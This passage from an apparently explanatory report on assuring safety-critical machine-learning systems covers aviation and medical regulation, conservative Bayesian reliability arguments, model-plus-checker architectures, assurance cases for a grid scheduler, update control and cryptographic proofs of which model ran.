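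**Management of training.** The developer records the network's architecture, the settings, the random starting values and the reason for stopping, so that somebody else can repeat the training or question a choice. The aim is also to show that performance on the examples will carry over to new cases. A standard result in statistics shows why this is hard. If training can choose among M possible models and uses *n* independent examples, then with 95% confidence no model's error rate on the examples differs from its true error rate by more than

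√( ln(40M) / (2*n*) ).

A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2^(32,000,000) possible versions. With 120,000 examples, the formula gives a maximum difference of about 960 percentage points. Error rates can't exceed 100%, so this guarantee is worthless. Tighter formulas exist, but developers still rely mainly on separate test data.

**Verification of the model.** After training, only one model remains, so M is 1. With 10,000 fresh images, the same formula gives a difference of at most 1.4 percentage points. This bound is useful if the images resemble those the aircraft will encounter. The developer also checks that small changes to an image don't cause large changes in the answer, using the kinds of tests and proofs described in earlier sections.

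**Verification of the implementation.** An aircraft's computer may be unable to run the model as trained, so engineers often store its weights less precisely. If weights between −1 and 1 have to fit into 256 evenly spaced levels, each can be off by about 0.004. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs, each at most 1, could then be off by almost 4. The errors usually mostly cancel, but the developer has to verify the converted model again because it differs slightly from the one that passed.

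EASA draws these steps as a W, with one V for producing the trained model and another for implementing it. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes MLEAP, a research project on three of the hardest parts: whether the data are representative, whether the model will generalise, and whether the model and its training are robust. EASA is using the findings in its rulemaking.

### The state of the rules in aviation

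None of this is yet a binding aviation requirement. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It covers systems that assist people (EASA's Level 1) and systems that work with people who oversee them (Level 2). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the proposal covers only supervised and unsupervised learning (from labelled and unlabelled data, respectively). The proposal also limits how critical an AI system's function may be and forbids systems to keep learning in service.

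AVweb reported on 10 September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas such as flight operations and air traffic control.

EASA's guidance is moving ahead of its rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge) and "advanced automation", or Level 3. At that level, the user may be somewhere else or not present at all. Consultation ended on 12 August. But Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect Level 2 systems to be approved before 2035.

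The UK's Civil Aviation Authority also found that the existing specifications for light aeroplanes didn't adequately cover machine learning, so it has consulted on a special condition.

The industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also late. The joint committee started in 2019. Its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A companion report on reinforcement learning isn't due until June 2027.

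As of August 2025, the draft standard covered only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change afterwards, and only functions up to Level C. It would therefore not cover a system whose failure could by itself cause a crash. Engineers might still use a learned component in such a system, because ARP4754A, the existing standard for aircraft systems, can allow a Level C component alongside an independent Level A one, such as a conventional guard.

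The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter approach. It told Halldale that AI should meet the same certification standards as any other aircraft system, and that a system is unsuitable if nobody can follow how it makes decisions. Applied literally, this would rule out almost any neural network, since nobody can trace its weights to requirements. EASA would keep the same safety expectations but change the evidence used to show that a system meets them.

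### Medicine, road vehicles and the EU AI Act

Medical regulators have more experience with learned systems, and they concentrate on how those systems are tested. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on the information it wants about AI-enabled medical devices. Much of that information concerns the reference standard, meaning whatever the developer treats as the right answer. If a panel of clinicians supplied the answers, the FDA wants to know how many clinicians there were, their qualifications, how they settled disagreements and how much their judgements varied. As with the divided panel of radiologists, these details can change which answers count as right.

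The FDA also asks whether the patients in the test resemble those who will use the device, and how results differ by sex, age, race and ethnicity. Test cases must be independent of training cases. Asking Epic these questions would have revealed the billing codes before any hospital switched the alarm on.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as a camera that can't see into a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI. Under it, developers derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, analyse how shortcomings in the data could lead to harm, verify and validate the component, and monitor it in use. They have to justify their own accuracy targets, because no single figure would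 suit both a parking aid and a robotaxi.

Researchers at the University of York designed a more detailed method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which they published in 2021. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role in the system and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements on the model.
3. Specify and collect the data, and justify that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
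4. Train the model and justify the choices made.
5. Verify the model on data its developers haven't had access to.
6. Integrate the model into the system and test it there.

Each stage produces evidence and a written argument for an assurance case. In the second stage, people have to make the requirements specific. "Stop for pedestrians", for example, might become "detect any pedestrian within 50 metres in at least four of every five camera frames". An assessor can then ask why four out of five is enough, and the answer depends on how long the car takes to stop.

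The EU AI Act applies more broadly but is less specific about numbers. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lives, but sets no numerical minimum. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. These requirements make good oversight possible, but the experiments on radiologists showed that people who are free to reject wrong advice often accept it. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough.

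These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Aviation gets these requirements through its own rules, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to them.

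### Does a careful process make a good product?

A developer could satisfy all of these rules and still not know how often the system will fail. Conventional software has the same problem. According to DO-178C, developing software to a given level doesn't imply any particular failure rate. The rates in the table above limit how often effects such as crashes may occur. Engineers calculate those rates from data on how often hardware wears out, and software has no equivalent number.

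Other industries have linked software development techniques to specific failure rates. The general safety standard IEC 61508 pairs its strictest level, for equipment in continuous use, with less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and recommends techniques for writing software at that level. In *Software Safety* (2001), John McDermid of the University of York found very little evidence that these techniques deliver that reliability.

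Some of the best evidence comes from the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Its makers developed its software to DO-178's levels, and Britain's defence ministry then had the software analysed. Peter Amey summarised the results in *Correctness by Construction* (2002). The analysis found safety-critical errors even in Level A software, and no statistically significant difference in remaining errors between Level A and Level B. The programming language made much more difference. Code in SPARK, a language designed to support proofs, had about a tenth as many errors as code in ordinary Ada, which had about a tenth as many as code in C.

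This is some evidence against the view that a higher level means better software, but it doesn't show that the process is useless. Levels A and B require nearly the same process, with 71 objectives for A and 69 for B. The study also counted errors in code, most of which would never have caused a failure in flight. Comparing Level A software with software written with no particular care would be more informative, but airliner flight controls don't use software of the second kind, so they can't provide that comparison.

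Airliners have depended on software for decades, and crashes caused by code that didn't meet its requirements are extremely rare. This record is encouraging, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to the development process. Pilots and duplicate equipment catch many failures, and there is no comparison fleet whose software was developed without the process.

When software has contributed to disasters, the requirements have often been at fault. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", which corresponds to Level C. The limit in the draft ED-324 therefore protects passengers only if somebody has correctly judged how bad a failure could be.

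Learned systems don't even have a record like that of airliners. An assessor could in principle treat a successful process audit as a test result. Suppose half of all submitted designs are sound, and 90% of the sound ones pass the audit. If 60% of the unsound ones also pass, a design that passes has a 60% chance of being sound, up from 50%. If only 10% of the unsound ones pass, the chance is 90%. Nobody has measured these pass rates for learning assurance, and measuring them would require knowing which designs were sound.

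The case for process evidence is stronger when it doesn't depend on estimating an error rate. Process evidence is valuable because it can expose errors that no amount of testing on the same data would reveal. For example, asking how the hospitals had treated their asthma patients would have exposed the misleading rule about asthma and pneumonia in a few minutes.

Development records can show that a test result is misleading. Suppose a developer has four X-rays of each patient and randomly sets aside 20% of the images for testing. For any test image, the chance that the patient's other three images were all set aside too is 0.2³, or 0.8%. More than 99% of the test images therefore show a patient who also appears in the training images, and the model may be recognising patients by their ribs or pacemakers instead of detecting disease. The record of how the developer divided the images reveals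 this mistake, which can't be detected from the accuracy figure alone.

A test score is weaker evidence if the team chose the best of many models. Suppose a team trains 20 models that are all 95% accurate, tests each on the same 500 cases and submits the one with the highest score. That model will score about 96.8% on average, through luck alone. The same score from a team that trained only one model would be stronger evidence. AMLAS deals with this by keeping the verification data away from the developers.

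Questions about the development process help only if the records are truthful and someone competent reads them. A company under pressure can write its justifications after the fact, and people given a long list of objectives may focus on completing documents instead of looking for mistakes. Assessors can guard against this by repeating a sample of the work. They might recount the images of snowy runways or retrain the model from the recorded settings, then check whether their results match what the developer reported.

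How much evidence about the development process is worth gathering depends on what else protects the user. EASA takes this approach to AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. If somebody fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may need no qualification. If people rely on the outputs in safety-related work without such a check, EASA wants the company to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. An AI system that drafts maintenance schedules could fall into either category, depending on whether an engineer has a complete specification to check the schedules against.

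## How can evidence about outputs and about the design be combined?

Assessors can combine the two kinds of evidence by first judging from the design how likely the system is to contain faults, then updating that judgement as the system runs without failure. This can support predictions over much longer periods than a clean record alone, but only if the initial judgement is justified.

### Updating confidence with clean hours

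An earlier section showed that if assessors know only that a system has run for *n* hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without one is about 50%. By the same calculation, the chance that it will run another 10*n* hours without a failure is only about 9%.

Now suppose the assessors examined the design beforehand and are 95% confident that it has no faults, where a fault is any flaw that could make the system break a safety requirement. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows how to combine this confidence with a clean record. It uses a form of conservative Bayesian inference, which updates a probability using new evidence while assuming the worst about whatever the assessors don't know.

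Let P be the assessors' initial confidence that the system has no faults, and *s* the chance that a faulty system would get through *n* hours without failing. A fault-free system always gets through. The overall chance of *n* clean hours is therefore P + (1 − P)*s*, and the chance of *n* clean hours followed by 10*n* more is P + (1 − P)*s*¹¹. Dividing the second by the first gives

chance of 10*n* more clean hours = [P + (1 − P)*s*¹¹] / [P + (1 − P)*s*].

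Nobody knows *s*, because nobody knows how often the system would fail if it were faulty. The assessors can calculate the result for every possible value of *s* and take the lowest result. The table shows this calculation for 10,000 clean hours and a P of 95%.

| If faulty, the system fails about once in | Chance that a faulty system passes the first 10,000 hours | Chance of 100,000 more clean hours |
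|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.005% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 hours | 37% | 98.1% |
| 41,000 hours | 78% | 96.4% |
| 100,000 hours | 90% | 97.1% |
| 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 99.5% |

The chance of 100,000 more hours without failure is at least 96.4%, whatever the failure rate of a faulty system. The chance is lowest if a faulty system fails about once in 41,000 hours, because it is then likely to pass the test but unlikely to last another 100,000 hours. A system that fails often would almost certainly have failed already, and one that fails very rarely will probably survive the next 100,000 hours too. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that a mixture of possible failure rates can't give a lower figure than the worst single rate.

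Most of that 96.4% comes from the assessors' confidence in the design. Even with no testing, the chance would be at least 95%, since a fault-free system never fails. Testing adds more over shorter periods. The chance of getting through the next 10,000 hours is at least 98.7%. If the assessors had started with only 50% confidence, the minimum chance of getting through the next 100,000 hours would be about 60%.

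A single failure also invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system has a fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that the worst-case confidence then falls to zero, and that no amount of later failure-free operation can restore it. The assessors need to know more about how a faulty system would behave, or they have to correct the fault and justify their confidence in the new version.

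The records also have to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car. In their example, engineers review 50,000 of its decisions and find two needless interventions and two missed hazards. A cruder log might record only four failures, without distinguishing the two kinds. Salako and Muhammad show that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when assessors try to use the logs cautiously. Labelling the decisions is also difficult because after each intervention engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

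### Where could 95% confidence come from?

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence that conventional software is fault-free. The organisation that made it may have made many similar products that proved fault-free, or its verification methods may be known to catch a high share of faults. Suppose programs of a certain kind contain two dangerous faults on average before verification, and verification catches 97.5% of them, leaving an average of 0.05. If faults occur independently, the chance that none remains is *e*^(−0.05), or about 95%.

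Both arguments rely on past products, but nobody can be certain that these products were fault-free. They may only have run for a long time without showing a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore treat such a product as having a failure rate at or very close to zero, which still supports useful predictions.

There is also little direct evidence that following a standard justifies a figure like 95%. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) explains that good safety-critical software should have almost no faults or failures once it is finished, so researchers can't evaluate standards by measuring reductions in faults or failures. He proposes experiments to test the theory that following a standard gives assessors confidence that software has no faults, and that they can use this confidence to predict that it will run without failing.

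Developers usually know before releasing a learned model that it makes some errors. An X-ray model, for example, gets some images wrong. If each wrong diagnosis counts as a failure, the model has faults, so P is 0 and the formula gives no guarantee.

Developers can try to estimate the failure rate instead. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine evidence about which inputs a classifier will receive with evidence about how often it errs on small variations of them. Suppose 98% of a hospital's X-rays are clear and the model misreads one in 10,000 of these, while 2% are blurred and it misreads one in 100. Its overall error rate is

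0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0003,

or three in 10,000. This is useful prior knowledge, but a model with an error rate of three in 10,000 certainly has faults.

A small network with a few numerical inputs is a better candidate for 95% confidence, because a verifier can sometimes prove that the network has the property in question. The remaining 5% would have to cover bugs in the verifier, rounding errors and mistakes in the specification. For a self-driving car, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests that prior confidence could be based on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop. These can avoid machine learning, so engineers can verify them by conventional methods.

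### An unreliable model with a simple checker

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how much a simple component can add to a complicated one. The work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main system contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. Its makers had to show only that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). The backup doesn't depend on software and is simple enough that engineers might be able to claim it has no design faults.

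The same reasoning applies to an AI model whose outputs go through a checker. Suppose the model produces an unsafe output once in 1,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the checker is imperfect, meaning that it would accept at least one unsafe output. The argument has three steps:

1. If the checker is perfect, it stops every unsafe output, so the pair can fail only if the checker is imperfect.
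2. Assume the worst about an imperfect checker, namely that it accepts every unsafe output the model produces.
3. The pair then fails only when the model fails and the checker is imperfect. The chance of this is at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000.

Littlewood and Rushby can multiply their two probabilities because only one of them is a failure rate. The other is the probability that the checker is imperfect, and whether the checker is perfect doesn't depend on how hard a particular demand is. Multiplying two failure rates would be the mistake that Knight and Leveson exposed when they showed that separately written programs fail together. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each of two programs fails independently on a tenth of the hard ones and never on the others. Each program fails once in 1,000 demands, so multiplying the rates would predict that both fail together once in a million,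 but they actually do so once in 10,000.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the checker is perfect and the pair never fails, and a 1% chance that the pair fails as often as once in 1,000 demands. Over 100,000 demands, the operator should expect either no failures or up to about 100, rather than one.

The result holds only if rejecting an output leaves the system safe and testers have measured the model's failure rate on realistic demands with a reliable oracle. Developers must also not have trained the model to pass the same checker, because its remaining failures would then tend to be ones the checker misses.

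The model and checker may also share a mistake, such as a specification that leaves out the capacity of a power line. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for the chance of a fault common to both:

chance of failure ≤ C + 1/1,000 × 1/100.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for such faults. The total is then 2 in 100,000. But if C is 1 in 1,000, the total is 101 in 100,000, and improving the checker barely reduces it.

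An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005 had a fault of this kind. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers for moving fuel between tanks and used whichever seemed healthier, but the one in use couldn't send commands to the pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer passed on its signal only if both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to a mistake in the requirements about how to judge whether a fuel computer was healthy.

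The 1 in 1,000 and the 1% are uncertain. If assessors are 95% confident that the model fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the chance that the checker is imperfect is below 1 in 10,000, their doubts add up to 15%, so they can be 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. This holds even if the two beliefs are not independent. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" component, which may fail, but extremely rarely.

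### Trusting the guard or trusting the model

Bloomfield and Rushby call relying on guards the dependability perspective. The alternative, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, is to claim assurance for the AI model itself based on how its developers trained, tested and analysed it. They place the two at opposite ends of a spectrum, according to how much of the safety argument depends on the model.

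The strongest argument for guards is that people can understand and verify them. Guards also remain useful when developers replace the model. Engineers have long used them with commercial programs of unknown quality, sometimes called "software of uncertain pedigree". Bloomfield and Rushby criticise much work on trustworthy models for not assessing realistically how bad a failure could be or how much confidence is needed. For example, some developers speak of existential risk, which would call for stronger assurance than aircraft software needs, but offer only testing and "red teams" (people who try to make the model misbehave) as evidence.

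Supporters of trustworthy models can reply that some decisions, such as choosing a sepsis dose, have no adequate guard, and that a self-driving car's guards either need machine learning too or may brake too often. A good model may also satisfy requirements that a checker can't enforce because nobody wrote them down. An AI medical adviser may not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion to improve on current care, so tests on a few thousand patients could provide much of the necessary evidence.

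The two-channel calculation uses both kinds of evidence. Reducing the model's failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 lowers the product of the two probabilities as much as reducing the chance that the checker is imperfect from 1% to 0.1%. A better model also triggers fewer rejections. When a checker covers nearly the whole requirement, as it may for a power schedule, an argument that relies mainly on the checker is clearly stronger. If it covers only a small part, people have to trust the model or a human reviewer with the rest, or not use the system for that decision.

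### Gradual deployment

A developer can start with a few copies of a system and add more as failure-free hours accumulate. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. An aircraft type may need assurance for a billion hours over its life, but perhaps only 100,000 hours in its first year, when few aircraft are flying. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing can support that first year. A failure-free first year can then support up to a million hours in the next stage, and so on.

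Philip Koopman, the safety specialist who warned about relying on combined crash figures, objects to bootstrapping based only on tests and growing experience. Without prior confidence in the design, each tenfold expansion has only a 9% chance of staying free of failures, so the developer would in effect be using the public to find out whether the system was safe. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Koopman accepts the method if the developer first has justified confidence in the design.

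Early users still face a higher estimated risk per hour than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical because the risk is tolerable from the beginning and the estimate falls as the record grows. This argument is reasonable when engineers can examine the system's design, as with a conventional flight control. It is harder to accept for a car that relies on a learned perception system, because the prior confidence is missing and pedestrians near the first cars haven't agreed to take part. A company could still begin with low speeds, safety drivers and a conventional backup, which limit the harm if its confidence proves mistaken.

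Bootstrapping also needs a plan for failures. Airlines and manufacturers report and investigate incidents, and regulators can order corrections or ground a fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-term safety, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect.

### An assurance case for the grid scheduler

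An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks one main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Suppose a grid operator wants to show that an AI scheduler, with its checker and fallback, will lead to an unsafe schedule at most once in ten years, or about 27 times in 100,000 days.

The operator could build the case from five claims. The figures in the last column are invented, but two of them are based on a figure of 0.6% from a real test.

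| Claim | Evidence about outputs | Evidence about the design | Unsafe schedules per 100,000 days if the claim fails as often as assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fidelity:** a schedule that meets the specification keeps the grid supplied | Replay past schedules in a detailed grid simulation | Trace every operating rule to a constraint, and have a second engineer derive the constraints separately | 5 |
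| **Soundness:** the checker accepts only schedules that meet the specification | Give the checker schedules with planted faults | Prove the checking program correct | 6 |
| **Valid data:** the forecasts and equipment records are accurate enough | Compare past forecasts with actual demand | Record where each figure came from and who may change it | 15 |
| **Adequate fallback:** a safe schedule is ready in time after a rejection | Run the fallback on difficult past days | Show that it doesn't depend on the network, and that the deadline leaves enough time | 6 |
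| **Rare rejections:** the operator seldom needs the fallback | Count rejections on past days | Show that the training cases cover the expected conditions | Included in the fallback figure |

Za'ter and colleagues' network, with its repair rules, produced 500 schedules, all of them feasible. By the rule of three, the rate of infeasible ones could be as high as 0.6%. If there is a 1% chance that the checker is imperfect, the two-channel bound is 0.6% × 1%, or 6 in 100,000. If the fallback is inadequate on 1% of the days when the operator needs it, that adds another 6 in 100,000.

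The total is 5 + 6 + 15 + 6 = 32, so the case doesn't support the claim of 27. Improving the checker alone could bring the total down to 26, but only if the checker were certain to be perfect. Improving the data would probably be easier. Comparing each forecast with an independent one might reduce the data figure from 15 to 10, and the total to 27. Adding the figures gives an upper limit even if the failures are related, because it counts days with two problems twice.

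The 1% figure for the fallback has to come from difficult days, not average ones, because the network is most likely to produce a bad schedule on an unusual day, such as a cold one without wind, and the fallback may also struggle then. The fallback also needs enough time to run. If it is a solver that needs up to 50 minutes and the network delivers its schedule half an hour before the deadline, the fallback is inadequate however good the solver is, because it may not finish in time.

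How often schedules are rejected determines how much the whole case depends on the fallback. At a rejection rate of 0.6%, the operator would need the fallback about twice a year. Without the repair rules, 342 of the 500 schedules were infeasible, so the operator would need it about 250 days a year and the AI would be of little use.

Rejections can also warn of trouble before anyone is harmed. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend monitoring such signs, called safety performance indicators. For a self-driving car, one such indicator might be how often it passes within a metre of a pedestrian. If the checker went from rejecting two schedules a year to two a month, it might still have stopped every bad one, but the operator would know that the network or the grid had changed.

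The other claims are narrow because they depend on the data claim. Tan makes every guarantee conditional on valid inputs and requires developers to state what counts as valid. For example, a perfect checker will accept a schedule that meets a forecast of 4,000 MW, even if demand turns out to be 5,000 MW.

#### The same claims for the sepsis adviser

Much of this argument doesn't carry over to a system that recommends sepsis treatment:

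- **Fidelity** fails for the main requirement. A specification can include the maximum dose and the patient's allergies, but not which treatment is best for her.
- **Soundness** carries over only for those limits. Engineers could prove a dose checker correct, but the proof would say nothing about whether a permitted dose is a good one.
- **Valid data** carries over in part. Software can question a weight of 800 kg, but it can't supply the signs of illness that a doctor noticed and didn't record.
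- **Adequate fallback** becomes a claim about the doctor. She has to decide well after seeing advice that may have influenced her.
- **Rare rejections** are easy to count but hard to interpret. If doctors reject 10% of the recommendations, the adviser may be wrong in those cases, or the doctors may be.

Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't help either, because nobody can establish a failure-free record without knowing which recommendations were failures. A hospital could make a good case for the narrow claim that the system never recommends a dose above the permitted limit, but it would need a prospective trial to claim that the system improves treatment.

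### Evidence expires when the system changes

A record of correct outputs applies only to the version of the system that produced it. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, warn that changing a learned component can invalidate a previously accepted assurance case. Even an improvement can do this. Suppose an update to a diagnostic model reduces its errors from 500 to 400 in 10,000 cases. The update may have corrected 300 old errors and introduced 200 new ones, in patients for whom doctors had learned to trust the model.

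Asaadi and colleagues suggest revising the written argument between missions and calculating a measure of confidence during operation. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow a runway's centre line. A separate statistical model estimates the probability that the aircraft is within two metres of the line. If that probability falls too low, the system can take precautions. The estimate could be wrong if conditions differ from the simulations used to build the statistical model.

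The system's architecture determines how much evidence a change invalidates. If the grid operator retrains the scheduling network, the specification, the checker's proof and the data controls remain valid, but the operator has to measure the rate of bad schedules again and test whether the fallback can handle the schedules the checker now rejects. If the utility builds a power line, the specification may be out of date even if the scheduling network hasn't changed. Updating an X-ray model that has no guard affects almost all the evidence about its diagnoses.

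Some evidence can still apply after a system is updated. Salako and Muhammad describe research that applies a system's record of safe operation to a new version if assessors can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. The assessors need separate evidence for that assumption. If they are only 90% confident that the new version is no worse, they can't use the old record to become 99% confident that this version is safe.

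#### Approving changes in advance

Reviewing every update from the beginning would discourage medical device makers from correcting known weaknesses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets them submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to do this in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

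A plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, sets out how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of an X-ray model might plan to retrain it for new scanners. The plan could require each new version to detect at least 90% of pneumonia cases on every type of scanner in a test on 2,000 fresh images. If a new version passes and stays within the plan, the maker can release it without another submission. If it fails, the maker has to keep the old version. A change outside the plan, such as using an adult model for children, generally needs a new review.

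The FDA thus does a single review of the process for making changes, and the maker gathers new evidence about outputs for each version. This is a sensible way to combine the two, but it doesn't show that future versions will be good. If an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing the test, and a maker tests 20 such versions, each on fresh images, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. An assessor therefore needs to know how many versions failed.

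#### Proving which model ran

Evidence about a tested version of a model is useful only if that version makes the decisions. A hospital that sends X-rays to a company's computers can't easily tell whether the company uses the approved model or a cheaper one.

A cryptographic proof of inference can settle this. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the company to one set of model weights without revealing them. With each diagnosis, it supplies a proof that running the committed model on the X-ray produces that diagnosis. The hospital can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation. If the company used different weights, it would have practically no chance of producing a valid proof.

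Producing the proofs takes far more computing than running the model. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could produce a proof for one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That might be fast enough for planning the next day's power schedule but not for a braking command. Proof systems also often replace the model's usual arithmetic with a rounded version, so developers have to test the rounded version.

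A valid proof doesn't show that the answer is right. The model that diagnoses pneumonia from the type of scanner would produce a valid proof with every wrong diagnosis. The proof also doesn't show that the X-ray belongs to the right patient, that the training data were sound, or that the doctor saw the answer the model gave. A certificate for a power schedule, by contrast, supports the schedule itself, whichever model produced it.
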